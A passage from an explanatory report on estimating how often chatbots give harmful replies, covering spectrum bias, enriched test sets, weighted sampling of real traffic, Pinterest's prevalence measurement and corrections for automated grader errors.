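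Medical researchers face the same limit in case-control studies, which recruit people with and without a disease separately. As *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains, the cases and controls come from a source population of unknown size, so researchers cannot calculate the probability of disease after a positive test result. A developer that samples conversations from its own logs can avoid this problem by recording each one's chance of selection and using it to weight the results to represent all traffic.

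### Why obvious cases flatter a test

Recalculating the precision is not enough if the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate also change outside the test set, as they often do. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) warned that a medical test can look more accurate than it is when researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which both raised high hopes and then disappointed doctors.

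Spectrum bias arises when a test is studied only on people with advanced disease and people in perfect health. Advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and people in perfect health rarely have conditions that could be mistaken for it, so the measured sensitivity is higher and the false positive rate is lower. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test tested at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who clearly isn't, whereas the general public includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

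They also work through an invented test for bacterial infection. In one study, the patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopedic clinic, and the test has a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 3%. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 8%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, the test's precision is 50% when calculated from the general-population figures. The study's figures give 78%, which is badly wrong even though the calculation uses the correct prevalence.

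Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured this inflation in 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a true case divided by the odds that it flags a harmless one. Studies that recruited sick people and a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies that tested an ordinary clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

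A threefold error in a grader's diagnostic odds ratio is less serious than it sounds. Suppose a grader appears to have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, which gives a ratio of 81. If the true ratio is 27, the sensitivity might be 84% and the false positive rate 16%. Among risky conversations, one alarm in 20 would then be real instead of one in 12.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 other studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had ratios 4.9 times as high, but there were only five of them, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the inflation could be enormous or absent. Nearly all of the effect came from a laboratory test for one class of bacterial infection, and it was much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Other case-control studies had an average ratio of 1.1, again with a wide interval.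 Together the two reviews make inflation likely, but they don't provide a correction factor that a tester could apply elsewhere. They also weakly suggest that comparing severe cases with healthy controls inflates results more than recruiting the two groups separately does. If so, including difficult look-alikes is the best way to protect an enriched test set against inflation.

The effect can be much larger for a particular test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without symptoms.

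The equivalent for a chatbot would be to check a grader only on replies that openly encourage suicide and replies about cooking. The grader might separate the two perfectly and still miss a reply that gently agrees with a user's reasons for dying. Testers tend to build such sets unintentionally. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* notes that researchers who select people whose condition they already know tend to choose clear-cut cases. A tester who keeps only the conversations on which all experts agree also ends up with clear-cut cases.

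Obvious cases are also easier for the model under test, since an explicit statement of suicidal intent is hard to overlook, so they lower its measured failure rate. Developers often look for difficult cases instead, which raise the rate. An enriched test set can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on who chose the cases and why.

### OpenAI's sensitive conversations

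In October 2025 OpenAI published results from three sets of difficult conversations, covering psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Each automated test had more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to elicit undesired replies. Automated graders measured the share of replies from the August and October versions of GPT-5 that complied with OpenAI's guidelines. Clinicians separately compared the October version with an older model, GPT-4o, on 677 responses about severe symptoms, 630 about suicide and self-harm, and 507 about emotional reliance.

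| Topic | Compliant replies, August | Compliant replies, October | Fall in undesired replies on the test set | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

An undesired reply here is any reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, a much broader category than failure as this report defines it. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic, so the August model's 27% compliance rate doesn't mean that it mishandled 73% of conversations with psychotic users.

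The clinicians' column uses a different baseline from the others, so its smaller numbers are not evidence that the automated graders were too lenient. The real-traffic estimate for self-harm includes the effects of both the new model and additional safeguards.

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because models had come close to perfect scores on its older tests. It built them around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it runs them without the safeguards that surround the model in the product. In 2026, it again warned that the error rates are not representative, and added that its results for users under 18 do not estimate how often bad replies occur. It also does not want readers to compare scores across system cards, because policies, graders and test cases change. Instead, it reruns older models on the current tests.

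Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, to see a larger variety of potential failures. In one case, the model refused to name a drug dose but then explained how to inject more safely. Many of the replies that counted as failures discouraged drug use. Anthropic also warns against comparing scores for long conversations between risk areas, because each area has its own grading rules.

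Google DeepMind publishes less. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results only as changes from the previous model, and one of them is 0.10 percentage points. A fall of that size would halve a failure rate of 0.2% but barely affect one of 10%, so an outsider cannot tell whether the change matters. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card uses the same format and describes the model as similar to its predecessor in safety, with few unjustified refusals.

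### Cases chosen because an old model failed

Building a test from past failures exaggerates progress. Suppose an old model fails in 1,000 of 100,000 risky conversations, and the developer turns those 1,000 into a test set. Half come from 500 conversations in which the model always fails. The other half come from 50,000 conversations in which it fails 1% of the time and happened to fail this time. If the developer runs the same model on the test set, it will fail about 505 times, so the failure rate will almost halve without any change to the model.

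Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A result that was extreme partly by chance will probably be less extreme the next time. The remedy is to rerun the old model on the finished set and compare the new model with that fresh result.

Even after the old model is rerun, the set still reflects that model's particular weaknesses. A new model might also fail in 1% of risky conversations, but in ones unrelated to the old model's failures. It would then fail about 10 times on the set, compared with 505 for the old model. That looks like a 98% improvement, although the two are equally dangerous in real use. The set would also contain only 10 of the 1,000 conversations in which the new model fails, so it would be nearly useless for finding out what went wrong.

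OpenAI's results partly fit this pattern. Undesired replies fell further on the test sets than in real traffic for severe symptoms and emotional reliance, but slightly less for self-harm, perhaps because real traffic had additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the test sets for severe symptoms and emotional reliance were new and that the company ran the August model on them retrospectively. The share of acceptable replies rose by 65 and 47 percentage points on these two sets, while changes on 11 older sets ranged from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 12.5. Some of the gains are probably real, because the October update focused on these two topics and on self-harm. But the share rose by only 5.9 and 8.5 points on the two older self-harm sets, perhaps because they started with higher scores. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement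 is real and how much comes from selection.

OpenAI acknowledges the effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It expected two older models to do worse than GPT-6 Astra because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show that Astra did not merely learn to resist familiar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage if that attacker was also trying to beat them.

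The argument for such sets is that nothing else supplies enough failures. If the old model fails on 20% of the set, about 200 independent conversations per model are enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Random traffic would require 50 million in the running example. Medical researchers have made the same compromise. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, reported that the very low prevalence of hearing loss had "compelled" them to use a case-control design for a study of school hearing tests, despite its known risk of spectrum bias.

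This defense is convincing only for testing whether a new model handles known dangers better than the old one. On all three of OpenAI's topics, the test set and the real-traffic estimate both showed an improvement. But the defense does not justify quoting the size of the improvement measured on the test set as if it applied to real users, and difficult prompts are generally a poor guide to real failure rates.

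A developer can compare models more fairly by choosing cases based on what the user wrote, regardless of how any model replied. The set then includes conversations that the old model handled well, where a new model may do worse. The failure rate in such a set is lower, so the set needs to be larger, with about 5,000 conversations per model if the old one fails in 1% of them. The developer can also keep a smaller collection of past failures, scored separately, to check that old faults have not returned.

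Both parts need new cases as users and models change. Whenever the developer adds cases, it should run the old and new models on the whole set again. It should also keep part of the set unchanged so that it doesn't mistake a harder test for a worse model.

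## Sampling real traffic without wasting reviews

Reviewers can measure the overall failure rate only on real traffic, but reading random conversations is a poor use of their time. In the running example, a reviewer who read 10,000 random conversations a day would find one failure every 100 days on average. Weighted sampling finds more failures for the same amount of reading by selecting suspicious conversations more often.

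To do this, the developer needs a risk score for every conversation, an automated guess that takes little compute and estimates how likely the conversation is to contain a failure. The score can often be wrong. Suppose the 10,000 conversations with the highest scores contain 9 of the day's 10 failures, and the other 9.99 million contain one.

### Weighting a lopsided sample

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, reviews a random sample from each and scales up the results:

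estimated failures = sum over all groups of (conversations in the group × share of its reviewed conversations that are failures)

Dividing the estimated number of failures by the total number of conversations gives the overall failure rate. Suppose the developer can review 10,000 conversations a day and spends half of the reviews on each group. The 5,000 high-risk reviews cover half of that group, so the developer will find 4 or 5 of its 9 failures on average, and each failure found counts as two. If the developer finds 5 there and none in the low-risk reviews, the estimate is 10,000 × 5/5,000 + 9,990,000 × 0/5,000 = 10 failures a day. Without the weights, 5 failures in 10,000 reviews would give a rate of 500 per million instead of one per million.

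Medical researchers sample in the same way. *Epidemiology of Alcohol Use in Late Adolescence in Greece* draws on a survey in which 5,614 school students filled in a screening questionnaire on mental disorders. The researchers then selected everyone in the top quarter of scores for a full psychiatric interview, along with 30% of the middle scorers and 10% of the bottom quarter. Each low scorer they selected represents ten students, just as each low-risk conversation the developer reviews in the chatbot example represents about 2,000.

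Groups are convenient but not necessary, because every conversation can have its own probability of selection. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator handles this general case:

estimated total = sum over all sampled items of y_i / π_i

Here y_i is 1 if conversation i is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and π_i is the probability that it enters the sample. Strief and Meeden explain in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that the weight 1/π_i can be read as the number of items that item i represents. A failure with a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection adds 2,000 to the estimate if it enters the sample and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. This is true even if the risk score is useless, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection.

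The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for samples in which the same item can come up more than once:

estimated total = (1/n) × sum over all n draws of y_i / p_i

where p_i is the probability of picking item i on any one draw. Each draw gives its own estimate of the total, and the formula averages them. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a course lesson, uses it to estimate the number of palm trees on 100 islands by picking islands with probability proportional to their area. An island with 1% of the land has 14 trees, which suggests a total of 1,400. An island with 5% comes up twice and has 50 trees, which suggests 1,000 both times, and one with 2% has 25 trees, which suggests 1,250. The average is 1,162.5. The four estimates are close because larger islands have more trees. If area had nothing to do with the number of trees, picking islands by area would not help.

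The same weighting also works on a model's random replies instead of on conversations, as Angell and colleagues show.

### Failures with low risk scores

The design is weakest in the low-risk group. The developer reviews only one in 2,000 of its conversations, so it will almost certainly miss the day's single low-risk failure. By the rule of three, 5,000 reviews that find no failures are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3/5,000, or about 6,000 failures a day in a group of 9.99 million. If the developer had instead sampled 10,000 conversations uniformly from all traffic and found no failures, the upper bound would have been about 3,000 a day.

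Weighting therefore makes the estimate of high-scoring failures more precise, but it can weaken the guarantee about low-scoring ones. In this example, it makes the developer hundreds of times more likely to find any given high-scoring failure, but it also doubles the number of low-scoring failures that could be going unnoticed.

If a low-risk failure turns up in the sample, it counts as about 2,000 failures, and the estimate jumps from around 10 failures a day to around 2,010. With one such failure a day in the traffic, this happens about once every five and a half years. On all other days the estimate is slightly too low, averaging 9. The rare huge overestimate brings the long-run average up to the correct 10, so the estimate is unbiased, but that is little help to someone who has to act on this week's number.

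The developer should still take that one failure seriously, because finding one in 5,000 reviews gives a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 11,000 failures a day in the low-risk group. It makes sense to check that the grader was right and then review many more low-risk conversations, especially ones that resemble the failure.

Standard software makes the problem worse. It estimates each group's uncertainty from the variation among the reviewed conversations, so it finds no uncertainty in a group with 5,000 clean conversations. The developer who found 5 high-risk failures would get an estimate of 10 a day with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16, although the same data are consistent with thousands a day. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes this problem in checks of algorithms that search medical records. When missed cases are rare,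 the sample contains few or none from some groups, and the confidence intervals become unreliable. It is safer to report the interval for the high-risk group and the rule-of-three bound for the low-risk group separately.

### Dividing the reviews between groups

Splitting the reviews equally was an arbitrary choice. The split that minimizes the variance of the estimate is called Neyman allocation:

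reviews in group h = all reviews × N_h S_h / (sum of N_g S_g over all groups g)

N_h is the number of conversations in group h, and S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. A group should get more reviews if it is larger or its outcomes vary more. When failures are rare, N_h S_h is close to √(group size × number of failures). In the example, this is √(10,000 × 9) = 300 for the high-risk group and √(9,990,000 × 1) ≈ 3,161 for the low-risk group.

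So the variance-minimizing split gives the high-risk group only about 9% of the reviews, although that group contains 90% of the failures. One low-risk failure with a weight over 1,000 adds more to the variance than nine high-risk failures with small weights. The table compares four ways to allocate 10,000 reviews.

| High-risk reviews | Low-risk reviews | Failures found per day, on average | Low-risk failures a day still possible if none appears |
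| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (uniform sample) | 9,990 | 0.01 | 3,000 |
| 870 (Neyman) | 9,130 | 0.8 | 3,300 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 9 | No limit |

Neyman allocation comes close to the uniform sample's guarantee and finds about 80 times as many failures. But on 44% of days it finds none, so a team that also wants examples to learn from may reasonably prefer the equal split. If reviews in some groups cost more, *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) divides each group's N_h S_h by the square root of the cost per review. If high-risk conversations take four times as long to read, this adjustment halves their number relative to the others.

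Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the developer is trying to measure. The usual solution is to estimate them from a small pilot sample of each group, but this works badly when failures are rare. If the pilot finds no failures in the low-risk group, it suggests that the group's outcomes never vary, so the formula assigns it no reviews. For experiments that divide subjects between two groups, *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves that using pilot results in the formula has an unlimited worst-case error, however large the pilot. Morikawa and colleagues found that such rules could do more than ten times worse when pilots were sparse. Their method chooses one review at a time and treats each group's variance as uncertain, so it keeps sampling groups that have had few reviews. On a dataset of online comments, it modestly reduced squared error, by about 7% to 14% compared with an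 equal split.

Other fixes suit common errors better than rare ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses pilots of ten reviews per group and adds half a success and half a failure to each result, so that no group appears to have zero variance. In the running example, if the pilots found no failures, this adjustment would give both groups an estimated failure rate of 4.5%. The formula would then divide the remaining reviews between the groups in proportion to their size alone, which would again give the developer a nearly uniform sample.

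In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a constant of 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. For a right-or-wrong outcome, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be more than 1.7 times another's. This limit worked well on ordinary benchmark questions, where the method needed 23% fewer labels on average. They also tried weighting questions individually, but this did no better than uniform sampling because the questions that a smaller model had wrongly marked as easy got the largest weights and dominated the estimate.

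For failures as rare as one in a million, it seems better to split the reviews between groups by judgment than by formula. The developer decides how many undetected failures it could tolerate in the low-risk group, reviews enough of that group to rule out a higher number, and uses the remaining reviews on the high-risk group. If the budget allows, it should review the entire high-risk group, which removes the sampling error there. Statistical agencies do this with the largest firms in business surveys. Winkler calls such a group a "certainty stratum" in *Sample Allocation and Stratification* (2009), a report for the US Census Bureau. He also repeats a rule of thumb that using more than six groups brings little benefit.

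### Effective sample size

Kish's effective sample size is a quick measure of how much precision unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of reviews. With 5,000 weights of 2 and 5,000 weights of 1,998, it is about 5,010, roughly half the number of reviews, because the high-risk reviews add almost nothing to the developer's knowledge of the other 99.9% of traffic. The same loss raised the bound from 3,000 to 6,000 failures.

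Kish's formula assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights. In the example they are strongly related, because most failures are in the group with small weights. The equal split gives an estimated total with the same variance as a uniform sample of about 50,000 conversations would. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about extreme weights, but it doesn't fully measure precision, and the developer should read it together with the number of failures found.

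### Pinterest's daily measurements

The image-sharing site Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of all views that go to posts that break a given policy. A post with a million views counts a million times as much in this estimate as a post with one view. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

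Every post that someone viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The probability of picking a post on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ determine how strongly views and the risk score affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so a post with twice the views is twice as likely to be picked. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every post eligible, even one with a score of zero. New posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

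The system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, computes −log(U)/weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. Posts with high weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to be kept. This method avoids having to hold the tens of millions of posts in memory.

A language model then labels each selected post according to a policy description that experts have reviewed. The risk score does not affect the label. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) explains why Pinterest requires this. Pinterest already uses such scores to enforce its policies, so reusing them as labels would be "grading our own homework". The measurement would miss the same low-scoring violations that enforcement missed, and the estimate would be too low. Human reviewers check a random part of the sample, and a separate analysis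 deals with the language model's labeling errors.

The final estimate is a ratio of two Hansen-Hurwitz estimates, one for views of violating posts and one for all views. It accounts for each post's probability of selection, so Pinterest can replace the risk score without changing what the estimate measures. When Pinterest replaces the score, it computes the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree. Analysts can also break down a single sample by country, post age or the part of the site where people saw the post.

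In three policy areas, violating posts were 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in samples weighted by both views and risk score as in samples weighted by views alone. Xu and colleagues illustrate the reason with figures that Pinterest altered for confidentiality. Sampling by views alone put about 80% of the sample in the lowest of ten score ranges and about 2% in each higher range. Sampling by views and score together put at least 7% in every range. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy area, which is enough to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. The system alerts an employee when a weekly change exceeds the smallest change it can reliably detect.

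To set up the system for a new policy, a team decides the smallest weekly change it needs to detect and calculates the minimum effective sample size needed to detect it. It runs the system for a few days with γ at 0 and at 1, and records the effective sample size, the number of violating posts and the width of the confidence interval. It then raises γ only until the sample contains enough violating posts, while keeping the effective sample size above that minimum.

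A simulation shows why the team should stop there. Dobi and colleagues created 300,000 artificial posts, of which about 0.5% broke the policy, and drew 10,000 at a time. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. At γ = 2, the interval narrowed by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the draws. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample broke the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. A handful of posts with extreme weights dominated each estimate, just as one low-risk failure does in the running example.

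They also tested a severely degraded risk score to simulate one that had become outdated. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size barely changed, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem. The violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, which is why Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violating posts.

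That result is reassuring for Pinterest but less so for a chatbot developer, because the simulated violations were 5,000 times as common as failures in the running example. Suppose the developer's score becomes outdated and places only 5 of the day's 10 failures in the high-risk group. Reviews of the low-risk group still find no failures on nearly every day, so the typical estimate falls from 9 failures a day to 5. The interval from standard software narrows rather than widens, and the model seems to have become safer.

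### From posts to private conversations

Most of Pinterest's design would work for a chatbot. A developer can sample from a stream, keep every conversation eligible, use scores only for selection, store the selection probabilities and tune the weights with a pilot. But views have no equivalent, because a private conversation usually has one reader. Labeling one popular post tells Pinterest about thousands of views at once, while reviewing a conversation tells the developer about that conversation only. (If the developer wants a failure rate per reply, the number of replies can take the place of views.)

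The floor needs more thought here than at Pinterest. Suppose the top 10,000 conversations each have a score of 0.5 and the rest each have 0.0005. Sampling 10,000 conversations in proportion to score then reproduces the equal split from the example, with weights of about 2 and 2,000. If one failure has a score of zero and the floor is one in a million, as in Pinterest's simulation, that failure has about a one in a million chance of selection and would count as about a million failures if selected. The estimate is still unbiased, but the sample will almost certainly miss that failure. The developer can instead choose the largest weight it will accept and set the floor to match.

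Pinterest also learns from popular violating posts that turn up in several daily samples. Experts study each one and decide whether the policy is unclear, the threat is new or the label is wrong. A private conversation with an AI system, by contrast, happens once, and only the user can report it. It is also far more personal than a public post. Pinterest's labeling system receives content without user identities, but a conversation can identify its author even after the developer has removed the name.

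### Tightening the low-risk bound

The direct remedy is to review more low-risk conversations. Lowering the bound from 6,000 failures a day to 100 takes 300,000 reviews that find no failures, or about two and a half years of work for one person spending a minute on each. Lowering it to 10 takes 3 million. An automated grader can process that many, and Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. But if the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will flag 30 of the 300,000. Each sampled conversation represents 33 low-risk conversations, so unless people check every flag, these errors would add about 1,000 false failures a day to the estimate.

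Using several different risk scores is cheaper. One might look at the user's words, another at the model's reply, and a third at what came afterwards, such as a complaint. A single score is unlikely to suit every kind of failure. *Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, warns that probabilities that are optimal for one variable may be far from optimal for others. Winkler makes a similar point about groups: dividing a population by one skewed variable may barely help with another that is unrelated to it. If the developer samples separately with two scores, a conversation's overall probability of selection is

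π = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂)

and the Horvitz-Thompson formula works as before.

Suppose a second score places half of the remaining failures in another group of 10,000. By reviewing 5,000 of these, the developer would find one more failure every four days. That is far more often than once in five and a half years, but the developer would have to do either 5,000 more reviews a day or fewer reviews elsewhere. The second score also doesn't improve the guarantee. However many scores the developer uses, if 5,000 reviews of the conversations that no score has flagged find no failures, there could still be about 6,000 failures a day among those conversations.

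Pooling results over many days tightens the bound without adding reviews per day, but it takes time. After 30 days with 5,000 clean low-risk reviews each, the bound on the average is 200 failures a day, and after a year it is about 16. A new model can fail in different ways, so the count should start again with each release, and a developer that releases a model every two months will never get the bound below about 100. A bound on the average also doesn't rule out a single day with far more failures.

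When failures are common enough to estimate a rate each day, pooling helps less if consecutive days resemble each other. Dobi and colleagues give the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of a seven-day average:

1 + 2 × sum over ℓ = 1 to 6 of (1 − ℓ/7) × ρ_ℓ

where ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart. If that correlation is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each further day, the factor is 2.4, and a week of data is worth slightly less than three independent days.

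### Traffic missing from the sample

Weights can correct for conversations that had a small chance of being sampled, but not for those that had no chance. Winkler notes that survey designers usually assume their list contains every member of the population and no duplicates. This is rarely true for a chatbot developer. Contracts may forbid the developer to read business customers' conversations, some users opt out of review, and others delete conversations before they can be sampled. People may be especially likely to delete the conversations most relevant to finding catastrophic failures.

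Suppose the developer cannot read 2 million of its 10 million daily conversations, and the other 8 million contain 8 failures. If the failure rate is the same in both parts, the true total is 10. If the rate is five times as high in the unreadable part, the total is 18, and the developer cannot tell from the sample which is correct. It should report what share of traffic its estimate leaves out, and should not apply the rate to all users without justifying that choice. It can sometimes improve the estimate by running a grader inside customers' systems and collecting only the counts, or by asking a random selection of the excluded users for permission, though those who agree may not be representative either.

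Timing can cause a similar gap. If a team samples only during office hours in California, it will miss most conversations held at night there, when some users in crisis may be more likely to write. Suppose a quarter of conversations take place at night but half of the failures do. A daytime sample would then put the overall failure rate at two-thirds of its true value. Sampling across the full 24 hours fixes this, as does treating each part of the day as a group with its own weight. Changes over the year are harder to handle, because exams, holidays and frightening news don't follow a daily cycle. A comparison between a model released in June and one released in December may mostly reflect differences between their users. Running both models at the same time, with users assigned at random, avoids that problem.

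Many conversations can also come from one person, especially in high-risk groups, because someone in a long crisis may write every day and get a high score every time. These conversations are not independent, so the developer should count both the failures and the users who experienced them.

A developer can also sample users first and then conversations from each user, a method Dobi and colleagues suggest for estimating how many people see a violating post. The probability of selecting a conversation is the probability of selecting the user times the probability of selecting that conversation from the user's history. If the developer reads one conversation from someone who had 40, a failure in it counts 40 times as much as a failure from a user who was equally likely to be selected but had only one conversation. Omitting this weight would underrepresent the heaviest users.

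## Correcting the estimate for grader mistakes

Sampling weights correct an estimate for the way the developer chose the conversations, but not for wrong labels. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. In the running example, it flags 9 of the day's 10 failures and about 10,000 conversations without a failure. A developer who counts every flag as a failure would estimate a failure rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 times the true rate.

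### Why false positives matter more than misses

Failures make up a share of traffic equal to the true rate, and the grader flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. It also flags a share of all other conversations equal to its false positive rate. Therefore

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

When failures are rare, the second term almost equals the false positive rate, so the measured rate stays near that level no matter how safe the model is. If the grader's sensitivity fell from 90% to 40%, its daily flags in the example would drop from 10,009 to 10,004. If its false positive rate doubled instead, they would rise to about 20,009.

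Dobi and colleagues, who run Pinterest's measurements, express this as a relative error:

(measured rate − true rate) / true rate = false positive rate / true rate − (1 − sensitivity + false positive rate)

Misses can lower the measured rate by no more than the true rate, but false positives can raise it to many times the true rate when failures are rare. If 0.1% of views on Pinterest go to posts that break a policy, a grader with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% will measure a prevalence of about 0.19%, which is 90% too high, and about half of what it flags will be harmless. For this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate is about 1%, and above that the measured rate is too low.

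This is another reason to grade only risky conversations. The model in the running example fails in 1% of them, and the same grader would measure 0.999%. The grader's false positive rate would probably be higher on risky conversations, because they are harder to judge. But even with a false positive rate of 1%, it would measure 1.9%, which is wrong by a factor of about two rather than 1,000.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

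A developer who knows the grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the same grader flags 0.12% of the conversations of a less safe assistant. The correction gives

(0.12% − 0.10%) / (90% − 0.10%) ≈ 0.022%

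so five out of six flags are false. But if the false positive rate is really 0.12%, the estimate falls to zero, and if it is 0.08%, the estimate doubles to 0.044%.

Ordinary error bars don't include uncertainty about the grader's false positive rate. If the measured rate comes from 1 million conversations, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.015% to 0.030% for the true failure rate. But suppose the developer estimated the false positive rate by having experts check 10,000 harmless conversations, and the grader had flagged 10 of them. The false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the true failure rate anywhere from zero to about 0.08%. To make this uncertainty as small as the sampling error, the experts would have to check about 830,000 harmless conversations.

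Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine both kinds of uncertainty in one interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(measured rate) + true rate² × Var(sensitivity) + (1 − true rate)² × Var(false positive rate)] / (sensitivity − false positive rate)²

When failures are rare, uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity hardly matters, because the formula multiplies it by the square of the failure rate. Experts should spend nearly all their time checking harmless cases, and Pinterest plans its checks this way.

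Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They used a tenth of the votes to measure GPT-4.1-mini's error rates as a grader. For six chatbots, the 95% intervals contained the true share of wins 95% to 99% of the time. However, none of the seven graders they examined on this task was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from human votes alone.

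Their condition for a grader to improve on human labels alone is much harder to meet when failures are rare. With the grader in the worked case and unlimited machine labels, the true failure rate would have to be at least about 0.14% to meet it. At 0.022%, the developer would get a more precise estimate by having the experts grade random conversations and ignoring the grader.

A pass mark runs into the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) turns an acceptable failure rate into a limit on the grader's measured rate:

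limit = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × acceptable rate

If the developer accepts one failure in 10 million conversations, a perfect model would get 10,000 flags a day on average and a model at the limit would get 10,001. The daily count varies by about 100 through chance alone.

The correction also depends on three conditions. The grader must flag a larger share of failures than of acceptable replies, and the result becomes unstable when the difference is small. The experts' labels must be right, which is hard to guarantee because clinicians often disagree. And the grader must have the same error rates on the experts' cases as in real traffic. Lee and colleagues show that if those error rates are known, the correction stays unbiased even when the share of failures differs. A developer can therefore measure sensitivity on a test set enriched with hundreds of failures,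 provided they are no easier to recognize than those in real traffic.

A grader's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to grade answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity exceeded its false positive rate by 38 percentage points for Qwen's answers but by 9 points for Gemma's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

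When failures are rare, a much smaller change in the grader's error rates can distort the estimate. Suppose an old and a new model both fail in 0.022% of conversations, but the new model's style raises the grader's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The measured rate rises to 0.14%, and a developer who reuses the old error rates will conclude that the failure rate has doubled.

Simulation methods can also understate the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 wrongly judged 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar. The study repeated the correction 10,000 times with randomly redrawn error rates, which is reasonable when the check has found 3 mistakes. But if a grader makes no mistakes on 94 harmless conversations, every redraw will also give a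 false positive rate of zero, although by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

### How Pinterest handles grader errors

Pinterest writes its grading prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level, and it normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between machine and human results approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. Below these thresholds, the correction would remove only a small bias and would add uncertainty about the false positive rate to the estimate. In the running example, false positives account for nearly all of the measured rate, so under Pinterest's rule the developer would always have to apply the correction, even though it is least reliable in that situation.

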